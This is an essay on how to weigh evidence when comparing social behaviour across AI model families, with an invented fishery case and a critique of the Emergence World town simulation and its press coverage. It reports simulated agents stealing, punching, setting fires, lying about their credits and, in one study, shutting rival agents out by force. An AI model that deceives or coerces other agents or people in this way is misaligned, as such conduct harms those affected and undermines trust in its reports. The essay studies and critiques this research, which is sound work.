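# Evidence Standards for Comparing the Social Behaviour of AI Model Families

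## What a claim about model families asserts

Researchers and companies now compare AI systems by how they behave towards one another, as well as by how well they answer questions. An investigator puts several AI agents into a bargaining game, a market or a simulated town and records whether they keep agreements, cheat, or use up shared resources. People tend to summarise the results by brand name, as in "Claude agents cooperate" or "Grok agents fight". A sentence like that can mean at least four things, and the evidence it needs ranges from little more than an accurate log, for the weakest reading, to evidence from outside the simulation, for the strongest.

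### Models, agents and families

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions. Strictly, a *model* is one trained system in one version, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most studies reach the model through its developer's online service, so they test a *snapshot*, the exact version that the service supplied at the time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier for a Claude model corresponds to one fixed snapshot, but the company sometimes changes the software around it, such as safety filters, which can cause small differences in behaviour.

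A bare model has no memory from one request to the next. It answers and stops, as Hugging Face's glossary for engineers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), puts it. It becomes an *agent* when someone places it in a program that lets it act repeatedly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide this cycle into three steps: the agent plans, acts through its tools, and observes the result, then starts again. They caution that saying an agent "plans" or "negotiates" describes a pattern in its output and doesn't imply that anything like human thought lies behind it. The same applies to "cooperates" and "cheats".

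The *scaffold* is the program around the model. It contains the instructions, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model. Some engineers call all or part of this the harness. In social studies the scaffold usually includes a *persona prompt*, a text that gives the agent its role, character and goals. The same model can act very differently with other prompts, tools or memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and the scaffold together.

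A *model family* is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, across sizes and generations. Claude is an example. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as its latest members, which follow many older models. The most expensive of these four costs up to eighty times as much as the cheapest for the same amount of text. IBM's *Class: LargeLanguageModelFamily*, an entry in a technical vocabulary, has a stricter definition that also requires the members to share an architecture. Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models, so most studies have to define a family by its brand name, which doesn't guarantee that the models have much else in common.

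A *run* is one complete play of a game or simulation, and a *condition* is one setting of whatever the investigator varies on purpose, such as which model drives the agents.

### Agents that share a lake

Agents interact whenever one can affect what another does or knows, for example through a message, a request from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) offers several commercial examples, including a purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent and rival agents that bid in an online auction. Researchers build smaller settings, such as a two-player game with a table of payoffs or a simulated town like the one that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues describe in *Emergence World* (2026). Since an engineer can start any number of agents from a single specification,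 every agent in a simulated town can run on the same model. A group whose agents all run on one model is a *homogeneous population*, and a group that runs on several is a *mixed population*.

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case in which two developers sell model families called Alder and Birch. An investigator wants to know how Alder 3 and Birch 2 manage a shared fishery under the rules of GovSim, a test that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, the catches become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons, and a group survives if it lasts twelve months without a collapse.

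Five agents can each take ten tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. If each takes just one ton more, the lake starts the second month at 90 tons, the third at 70 and the fourth at 30. That is less than the 55 tons the agents want, so they empty the lake and ruin the village.

The investigator sets up three conditions: five Alder agents, five Birch agents, and a mixed lake with four Alders and one Birch.

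### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose the investigator runs each condition once, and the Alder lake survives the year while the Birch lake is empty in month four. The most modest claim to report is that this run ended this way. Such a **run claim** needs a complete record and a definition of collapse that the investigator fixed in advance. It can still be wrong if the investigator relies on what the agents say, since a Birch agent may promise restraint in every discussion and take eleven tons every month. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason, and gives the example of a booking agent that reports a flight as booked when the database contains no reservation.

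"Alder 3 tends to preserve the lake under these rules, and Birch 2 tends to empty it" is a **model claim**: *this model tends to act this way in this set-up*. In addition to the evidence for a run claim, it needs enough independent runs of each model to tell a tendency from luck. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and an early difference in phrasing can affect months of later conversation. If both models preserve the lake in exactly half of their runs, a single run of each will produce one survivor and one collapse half the time, wrongly suggesting that the models differ. Real models can be about this inconsistent. GPT-4o, the best performer that Piatti and colleagues tested, lasted all twelve months in 53 per cent of its runs across the fishery and two similar games.

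The phrase "in this set-up" also covers the other agents in the group. In the mixed lake, the four Alders may take their ten tons each and still lose the fishery, because a single Birch that takes twenty brings the total to 60 and empties the lake in the third month. Whether the lake survives depends on the whole group, so a claim about Alder 3 has to rest on what the Alder agents caught.

Most headlines are about model families rather than runs or single versions. "Alder conserves shared resources better than Birch" is a **family claim**, meaning that one family differs from the other across models and set-ups. A family claim requires everything a model claim does, and the difference must also recur across several models from each family and several set-ups, with everything except the model held equal.

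That requirement combines two generalisations, one across models and one across set-ups, and either can fail. Models within a family may behave differently. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet never kept a resource going for the full year, while Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent of runs, so testing only Haiku would have given a very different picture of "Claude" from testing only Opus. Those models are long out of date, but the point still holds. Results may also differ between set-ups. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini failed the ordinary fishery but passed a version in which the agents had to clear away harmful rubbish. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote a persona from plain prose into a bullet list without changing its meaning,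 and GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation in a two-player game fell by 76 percentage points. The largest gap between formats in DeepSeek-V3.2 was about one point. If a change of layout can alter one model's behaviour and barely affect another's, the ranking of the two may depend on a choice that nobody considered part of the experiment.

A family claim is also vague about time. It may describe the Alder models on sale today as a group, or it may mean that something in the developer's methods produces restraint, in which case it also applies to Alder 4, which does not exist yet. The second reading requires a difference that has persisted from one generation to the next. People easily assume it because the brand name stays the same when the models change.

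The last claim is the **deployment claim**, that *the difference will appear in real use*. If it is true, a water company that hands its share of a reservoir to Alder agents will see less overuse than a neighbour that relies on Birch. Supporting it takes the evidence needed for a family claim, plus evidence that agents behave in service as they do in the game. Methodologists divide this problem into construct validity (whether the catch in a toy lake measures restraint at all) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the toy lake). Real agents have different scaffolds and tools, and their owners step in when money is at stake. There is also little real use to compare with. When Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, so for now a deployment claim about a fishery-like setting is mostly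 a forecast.

Ye and colleagues also propose a ladder of claims, which runs from exploratory probes through claims about mechanisms to claims about policy. Their ladder sorts claims by what people want to do with a simulation, while the four rungs above sort them by how far a result is supposed to apply. Their rule that claims should be "no stronger than the robustness audits that support them" applies to both ladders. An audit here is a check that the result survives reasonable changes to the design.

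### Simulating people and testing agents

The word "simulation" hides a confusion between two projects that often use nearly identical software.

Social scientists use AI agents as substitutes for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes their appeal as flexible proxies for individuals when a real experiment would be costly, slow or unethical. A fisheries economist might give Alder agents the personas of villagers to learn how an actual village would respond to a quota. The economist is not interested in Alder itself. A good simulation would show how the villagers behave, without visible traces of Alder's own tendencies.

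Comparisons of model families are about the agents themselves. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) treats the social tendencies of different models as a question to answer before replicating human patterns. Here the villagers are only a means of studying Alder.

The same observation can count as a defect for one purpose and a result for the other. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which still uses the GovSim fishery, gives an example in which all five agents ask for exactly ten tons in the first month, though no one had proposed it. No human village is so uniform, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists this lack of variety among the known weaknesses of AI agents as models of people, so the economist would be right to worry. Someone about to deploy five Alder agents should record it as a finding, perhaps an unwelcome one, since agents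 that all make the same good choice can also all make the same mistake.

Persona prompts also change their role. The economist needs them to make the agents act as villagers. In a test of Alder, however, if the prompt describes a profit-minded fisher and the agent overfishes, the investigator may have measured how well Alder plays a part. A model of society also has to match data about people, while a test of agents has to match the agents that companies actually run, so it doesn't matter whether human fishers would have done the same.

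A study's software does not show whether the study is about language models or people. Piatti and colleagues, for example, present GovSim both as a way to test the cooperation of language models and as a possible platform for theories of human psychology. A reader has to check which of the two the conclusion is about. Still, the two kinds of study share methods and so can share weaknesses. Ye and colleagues limit their argument to simulations of human behaviour and explicitly exclude systems built for evaluation, but the weakness they describe can arise in both, because one agent's altered reply becomes the next agent's input and small differences can grow.

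### Who relies on such claims

Buyers have the most direct use for claims about model families. According to Anthropic, a company that has its own tests can move to a new model in days, while competitors without tests face weeks of checking. Companies without tests may be tempted to rely on a published comparison instead. If the comparison is wrong, a company may rebuild its prompts and tools around a difference that came from one lucky run. It may also put an agent into a shared market because the brand has a reputation for restraint, and lose money when the agent doesn't show it. A buyer seldom needs a family claim. A claim about the specific model version on offer, in a set-up close to the intended job, would be more useful and easier to establish.

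Safety evaluators have to test models in groups because, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources stresses, a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. The more serious error for them is false reassurance, where they clear a model to work among other agents because the lake in its test happened to survive. False alarms also do harm, because they use up time needed for other models. Automated tests, which software grades, are "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

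Journalists pass these claims on to the public, usually in a stronger form. The headline of Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), in the Chinese technology press, said that Claude built a utopia and Grok was wiped out in four days. It was based on one run each of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast in the town simulation by Akkil and colleagues. In November 2026, *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) still presented a simulation as a contrast between models that made stable homes and models that burned everything down. The headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* at least also asks whether agents would do the same in the real world. If a claim is wrong, the outlet has to publish a correction at most, but the developer may carry an undeserved reputation, good or bad, for much longer, and readers may trust or avoid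 a product for no reason.

Regulators work with categories, and a family name is a convenient one. But a rule that singles out Birch because Birch 2 emptied a lake would burden untested Birch models and let through an Alder model that behaves worse. The developer's next release could also make the rule obsolete. Officials acting on such results need to know how uncertain the results are. NIST warned in 2026 that common analyses of benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty, which can make sound decisions difficult or impossible.

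## The Emergence World study and what it reported

The headlines about a Claude utopia and a Grok extinction come from one study. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, announced it in a blog post in May 2026, and six of its researchers gave the details in a paper soon after. Akkil and colleagues argue that most tests give an agent one task and score it within minutes, although companies will want to run agents for weeks. So they built a simulated town that keeps running, so that alliances, feuds and gradual changes in behaviour have time to develop. Their comparison of models, which became the most widely repeated part of the study, was offered as a demonstration of what the town can reveal.

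### The town and its residents

The town has more than 40 places, including homes, shops, a public library, a town hall and a police station. Its clock and weather follow New York's. Its ten residents are agents, each with a fixed name, role and personality, and they can read live news and search the internet. Lovely, the community anchor, organises events and keeps the town's history, while Horizon, the explorer, tries out every location and publishes what it finds. Some roles come close to encouraging misconduct. Anchor's title is conflict mediator, but its instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontation among the suggested methods. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is instructed to "take what you can", and Flora, who manages resources, may use them to "destabilize rivals".

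The residents act only by calling tools, each a command for one kind of action. There are more than 120 tools, for actions such as walking, talking, voting, writing blog posts and running code. About 30 are always available. The others appear when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant or when circumstances allow. For example, an agent can file a complaint only at the police station. Four attack tools let an agent punch or intimidate another, steal its credits, or set fire to a building, which then stays closed for four hours. Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas".

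The software rebuilds each agent's prompt every turn from the agent's role, stored memories, relationships, current needs and the name of its underlying model.

Energy is the most important need. It falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. To get more, agents present their recent achievements at a regular contest and vote on who deserves a grant of credits. They can also ask one another for credits or steal them.

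A second need, influence, gives agents a reason to use the attack tools. According to the prompt every agent read, an agent can restore its influence by winning votes or writing good blog posts, but also by asserting "social dominance" through punches, threats, kisses and hugs. The next sentence of the prompt calls physical violence criminal. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which rebuilt the town from the released material, concluded from the logs that influence had no effect in practice.

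The residents govern themselves by voting on proposals, which any agent can write. A proposal passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it. The author's support counts automatically, so a proposal needs six more votes in a full town. A separate language model then carries out the decision, which may amend the town's constitution, add a tool, or create or delete a resident.

The researchers stated the rules but did not enforce them. The prompt describes violence and theft as crimes, and the description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". As Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, a complaint at the police station had no effect, and nobody punished any crime. The designers deliberately left out enforcement because they wanted to know whether agents follow shared rules without it. Any punishment would have had to come from the residents'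 votes.

### Five worlds, fifteen days

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town, which they call worlds, for 15 days in real time. Four worlds used one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT agents. To limit the cost, the researchers used cheaper models than the developers' flagships. Roles, starting credits, tools and rules were the same in all five worlds.

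The table gives the main results, with the crime counts from the blog post.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The Emergence World study defines crimes as punches, thefts and fires that succeeded. It reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

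Within a day of starting, the Claude agents had adopted twelve measures, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public claims be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the agents' prompt included an instruction not to "simply vote 'for' everything". The voting rule may partly explain the near-unanimity. A proposal passes automatically once six colleagues have backed it, and the average of just under six votes per proposal suggests that voting often ended before the last few agents had voted. The Claude world also had the most confirmed lies, mostly from agents that claimed to have no credits and begged for one while they still had some.

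It is less clear whether the Claude world was also the most politically active. Akkil and colleagues say in the blog post that it had the highest civic participation, but in the paper they say the mixed world did.

In the Grok world, fighting started on the first evening, when Blackbox punched Anchor at 18:25 and Anchor punched back within a minute. Just over an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day. The researchers report that the whole population was dead within four days, although an appendix lists rule-breaking actions in this world on six calendar dates.

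Extinction in this town is weak evidence of violence, because an agent can die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove it. The Grok agents therefore couldn't have killed each other directly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that the deaths in the logs appear to come from lost energy, and that some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. One Grok agent, Mira, told the others that it was dying and needed a credit while it held about fifteen, and it never recharged. Crime may still have contributed, since theft takes away the means to recharge. But the GPT-5-mini agents also ran out of energy, within seven days, and they had committed only two crimes.

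The Gemini world had the most crimes but lost no agents, and its crime count was still rising when the run ended. Its agents had long, philosophical conversations, but much of what they discussed had no basis in the state of the town. The researchers call this "shared hallucination". The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on any. In the mixed world, the survivors approved the creation of a new resident called Lux, published a letter of welcome and spent several days preparing, but Lux never appeared.

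Akkil and colleagues also labelled each world by hand, using written criteria. They labelled only Grok's world "collapse", and called GPT-5-mini's "dysfunction" and the mixed world "complexity". Yet their criteria define collapse as fewer than half of the original agents remaining, which was true of all three. The criteria for dysfunction also require an intact population, but every GPT-5-mini agent had died. The labels are better read as descriptions of what struck the researchers about each world than as strict applications of the criteria.

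### What the researchers claim and what they disown

Akkil and colleagues report three findings. First, the worlds started alike but ended very differently. Second, the differences were visible within the first week, so it may be possible to predict the outcome of a long run from its early days. Third, agents on the same model behaved differently when they shared a world with agents on other models, which the researchers call "normative drift". Two Claude agents committed three offences between them in the mixed world, while the Claude world had none. The researchers conclude that safety testers should examine both the model on its own and the whole system in which an agent works, including the other agents.

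The blog post goes further, arguing that agent societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually, so watching and stepping in may be too slow. It describes Mira's decisive vote for its own deletion as a research milestone. It also notes that the Gemini world was both the most inventive and the most violent, and suggests that agents built for creativity "may be structurally predisposed to behavioral instability". That suggestion covers a whole class of AI systems but is based on one inventive world.

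In their limitations section, Akkil and colleagues write that the results come from one representative run per condition. They make "no statistical claims about model rankings" and ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. They also list as limitations the fixed cast of ten agents, the choice of cheaper models, and the fact that their counts are imperfect measures of concepts such as crime or governance. The blog post has a similar sentence about causal claims, directly after the remark on creative agents.

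The researchers' definition of their crime measure goes beyond these limits. They write that a high count under identical rules shows that the tendency to coerce is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". This is a causal claim about the model, made before any results are presented, and the design could not support it even with many runs. If Grok agents reliably commit more crimes than Claude agents in the same town, the difference between them comes from the model, but the amount of crime may still depend on the town, where the prompt presents punching as a way to gain influence and one role calls for physical confrontation. Without those lines, both counts might be close to zero. The researchers' own third finding also suggests that the environment matters, since the Grok agents broke far fewer rules among agents on other models than among themselves.

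The paper and the blog post also differ on why the mixed world's crime curve climbs and then levels off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had run its course or that the group had developed some restraint. The blog post dates the change to the deaths of seven agents, which is a much simpler explanation.

Most of what Akkil and colleagues establish is at the lowest of the four levels of claim. The outcomes in the table are run claims, with fairly detailed support from the logs and worked examples. The definition of the crime measure is a model claim, worded so as to exclude any role for the set-up. The suggestion about creative agents is broader than even a family claim, because it would apply to any developer's models. Their argument for testing whole systems needs less support, because one agent that behaves differently when placed with different agents is enough to show that such changes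 are possible.

### The runs that remain unpublished

In both the paper and the blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times and that the "qualitative macro-behavior" of each world was consistent, while specific numbers varied. If that is right, the results could support claims about the models, and Grok towns may well tend to die out while Claude towns tend to survive.

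The researchers do not say how many times they mean by "several". If it means at least three, they had fifteen or more runs and reported five. The appendices cover the tools, the prompts, the model versions, the method for detecting lies and a few episodes from the worlds, but they contain no results from the other runs. The researchers also do not explain how they chose the representative runs, and they promise to release logs only for those.

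The project's public page gives no further information about repeat runs. In its June 2026 version, Akkil and colleagues link to one replay for each world and list the data on the agents' tool use as "coming soon". The company has since released that data. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who worked with those logs in the autumn, count five runs, one per world. The public material doesn't contradict the statement about repeat runs, but it gives outsiders no way to check it.

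"Consistent macro-behaviour" could mean that every Grok population died within a week, or that most Grok runs were violent and some had survivors. For Claude, it could mean that agents never committed a crime, or that they committed a handful in some runs. A short table of survivors and crimes for every run would show which of these happened.

In September 2026 Emergence published a second experiment, Emergence World 2, which ran seven worlds for 16 days. Wallstreetcn's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* (2026) reports that the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information, and that in one scenario the agents voted to "kill" another agent based on a false report they had not checked. The new shocks alone keep the second experiment from being a repeat of the first, and the company had also planned to use newer models for its second season.

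### How the press told it

The most careful version appeared in Verdict, a business technology publication, which reported that systems on different models "can produce sharply different long-run behaviours under identical rules". The word "can" keeps this close to a run claim, since it means that such differences occurred but not that they would occur again.

In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) gave Fortune's readers a ranking, with a headline saying that "Claude was the safest" and that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct. The article names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other versions further down, but it opens by referring to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, so most readers will take it as a family claim about the products they know. Angelo then moves towards a deployment claim by calling the results a cautionary tale and discussing companies that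 already use agents to carry out entire business processes. The article omits the repeat runs and the researchers' refusal to rank models, and it misreports the 332 votes that the Claude agents cast as 332 votes in favour.

Live Science opened its article by reporting that, according to the researchers, the models were inclined to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personality traits. This explanation doesn't fit the Grok world well, where agents were punching each other on the first evening, or the Claude world, where agents had the full fifteen days and committed no crimes. It fits the Gemini world somewhat better, since the crime count rose steadily to the end, but a tendency present from the start could equally produce a steady rise.

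*Research simulation*, Riethmüller's article for the German technology site heise, ran under the headline "How different AI models would rule the world". The headline is a claim about how the models would behave if deployed worldwide. It also misdescribes the set-up, because no model ruled anything. Ten agents with conflicting roles shared each town, and each had one vote. A disorderly town might reflect how those agents dealt with each other, and is little evidence of how the same model would govern if it were in charge.

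*Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, made the strongest claim about model families. It attributes the outcomes to how each developer trains and constrains its models, which it says makes Claude tend towards order and Grok towards breaking rules. But the study included only one model from each developer and did not vary training, so it could not test this explanation. The report also says that the Grok agents died because of theft, assault and arson, which leaves out how agents in this town actually die.

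Other retellings changed names and numbers. Moneywise, a personal finance site, reported 204 crimes in the Grok world instead of 183. It also wrote that "OpenAI failed to form a functioning society", attributing one small model's result to the whole company. Only the Claude world had both a full population and public order, but Yetman credited "some models" with stable homes.

The study also appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, a database that policy staff may consult. The OECD's entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), has an AI-written summary that links the simulated arson and theft to the risks of using autonomous agents in the real world. The summary mentions Gemini and Grok but not Claude, whose agents had the same tools and committed no crimes. The OECD notes that the monitor's contents do not represent its official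 views.

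## Choosing models that can stand for a family

Emergence World used one model from each developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini differ in developer, release date and price, and probably in size. Any of these might explain why the Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution while the GPT town died out without casting a vote. These causes are *confounded*, meaning they vary together, so the results can't separate them. Running each town a thousand times would show whether the two models behave differently, but not whether other Claude and GPT models differ in the same way.

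Models in the same family typically share a pre-training method (pre-training is the first stage of training, on general text), according to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 models from five families. But they differ in size and in whether they were trained further to follow instructions. Social behaviour could depend on the features they share or on those that differ, and an investigator can only find out by testing several models per family.

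### Runs within models, models within families

A study that does this has a *nested* design, with several runs of each model and several models from each family. Each result is then the sum of four parts:

result = overall average + family effect + model effect + luck of the run

The family effect is what the Alder models have in common, and the model effect is how far Alder 3 departs from the typical Alder model. Repeated runs average out chance variation. But if Alder 3 is the only Alder model in the study, the study measures only the sum of its family and model effects, and no calculation can separate them.

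Suppose the investigator runs the fishery 1,000 times with each of six models and counts how often the lake survives the year. Here are two invented outcomes.

| Model | Survival, narrow spread | Survival, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 3 Mini | 70% | 50% |
| Alder 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Alder 2 | 80% | 100% |
| **Alder average** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Birch 2 Mini | 40% | 10% |
| Birch 2 | 45% | 45% |
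| Birch 1 | 50% | 80% |
| **Birch average** | **45%** | **45%** |

The family averages are 30 points apart in both columns. In the narrow column, every Alder beats every Birch, and the standard deviation within each family is five points. In the wide column, the standard deviations are 25 points for Alder and 35 for Birch, and Birch 1 beats two of the three Alders. An ordinary t-test that treats the six models as samples from their families gives a 95 per cent interval for the gap of 19 to 41 points in the narrow column and −39 to 99 in the wide column. The wide column therefore leaves open that the families may not differ at all, or that Birch may be better.

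An investigator who tested only Alder 3 and Birch 2 would see 75 against 45 in either case. With 1,000 runs of each, the interval for that gap would be about 26 to 34 points, which looks impressively precise but describes two models. It gives no clue to which column is the true one, because nobody can estimate a spread from a single value. (The formula for a standard deviation divides by the number of models minus one, which here is zero.)

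More runs don't help. With *m* models per family and *r* runs per model, the variance of a family's average is

V(models) / *m* + V(runs) / (*m* × *r*)

where V(models) is the variance between models of the family and V(runs) is the variance between runs of one model. Raising *r* shrinks the part that comes from runs and leaves the part that comes from models untouched.

The calculation treats the tested models as a sample, which isn't always right. If the claim covers only the Alders on sale today, the investigator can test every one of them, and the average is a fact about the current range. The spread is essential when the claim also covers future models such as Alder 4. How much the models differ also matters. One model with two settings, or two snapshots a month apart, adds much less information than two separately trained models.

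### How much models of one family differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including several versions of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the standard version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets none. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for models from three developers, leaving out two model variants that differ only in having reasoning switched on.

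| Developer | Cheaper models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8 | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5; Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |

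The rates can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the opponents differed. The cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies, such as copying the partner's last move, while the larger models played only the fixed strategies.

Someone who picks one cheap model per developer from this table can get opposite results depending on which models they pick. GPT-4o Mini scores 50 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 8, which would suggest that GPT cooperates and Gemini doesn't. GPT-5 Mini scores 6 and Gemini 3 Flash scores 57, which would suggest the reverse. Both comparisons are correct about the individual models, but they contradict each other as claims about families.

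Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does. But the supporting table gives only averages and ranges for each developer, and Affonso acknowledges in the supplementary notes that formal tests between developers would be underpowered with so few models. Differences between developers account for about two fifths of the variance in the 18 rates above, and differences among models from the same developer account for the rest. The developer share is partly an artefact of model size, since four of the five Claude models are large and five of the eight GPT models are small.

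The standard deviation of these rates among models from the same developer is about 19 points. With that spread, a study would need at least five models from each of two families to distinguish a 30-point gap between them from zero at the usual 95 per cent level. Comparing models of similar size and date should reduce the number of models needed.

The generations also don't follow a trend that anyone could extrapolate. The GPT Minis became steadily less cooperative and the Gemini Flash models steadily more so. Among the larger models, cooperation fell by 20 points from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro but rose by 25 points from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. The most striking figure in the paper, OpenAI's fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, comes from comparing a Mini with a Nano, which differ in size as well as generation.

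Differences can be even larger among small open-weight models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had pairs of agents running the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for most models. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size, in 100%. Size made as much difference as generation. Within the Qwen3 generation, the smallest model never cooperated and the next smallest always did. The seven Qwen models therefore covered the entire possible range of cooperation rates, so adding five models from other developers could not widen it.

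Model size also had no consistent effect. In a game where four agents contribute to a common pool, the two smaller Qwen3 models contributed everything in the last round and the largest contributed nothing, whereas in the Qwen2.5 generation the larger model contributed more. Some of these results are fragile. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. The results show that a single Qwen model can be a poor stand-in for the family, but the models tested are far weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the results can't show how much those vary.

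OpenAI's flagships changed abruptly too. In the Centipede Game, two players take turns choosing whether to take three quarters of a pot and end the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models on two versions of the game. When the last pass led to an equal split, GPT-5.1 passed at every turn. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, chose to take from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting a tendency to please users, though they didn't test this.

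Differences between models still affected the results more than the version of the game or whether the prompt asked the model to choose for itself or to predict a human's choice. So wording alone does not explain these differences. A model can have quite stable tendencies that the rest of its family lacks.

Anthropic has compared generations of Claude in a setting closer to real work. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three agents on the same model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and sorted the endings into four groups:

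- **truce**, where all the agents agreed on a way out
- **force**, where one agent shut the others out
- **passivity**, where all but one gave up
- **not settled**.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Generation may not fully explain this difference, because Mythos 5 may also be a larger model. It costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026). A comparison within the Opus line is cleaner. Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved, while Opus 4.8 settled most of them within two hours. More capable models didn't always reach a truce peacefully. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done before the agents reached a truce.

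The models also differed in two other experiments in the same series. When four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other Claude models. When up to 80 agents wrote a computer game together, those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but completed few. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and also had a high completion rate.

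The crime-free town in Emergence World ran on Sonnet 4.6, which is also within three points of the other large Claude models in Affonso's games. Models in a family can therefore look alike on one measure and differ on another, so researchers who find little spread in a prisoner's dilemma can't assume the same for conflicts over shared work.

### Matching like with like

A study that tests more models still has to choose which ones to compare. Most comparisons pair flagships, the best model each developer sells. This suits a buyer who wants the best available, but the models can differ widely in price. In PitchBook's 2026 list, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol, $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, $12 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and $6 from Grok 4.5. It also isn't always clear which model is the flagship, since Anthropic was selling Mythos 5 above Opus 4.8.

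Matching by price suits a company with a fixed budget. The cost of a completed run is a better basis than list price, because some models write far more than others to finish the same job. Measuring it requires a pilot test.

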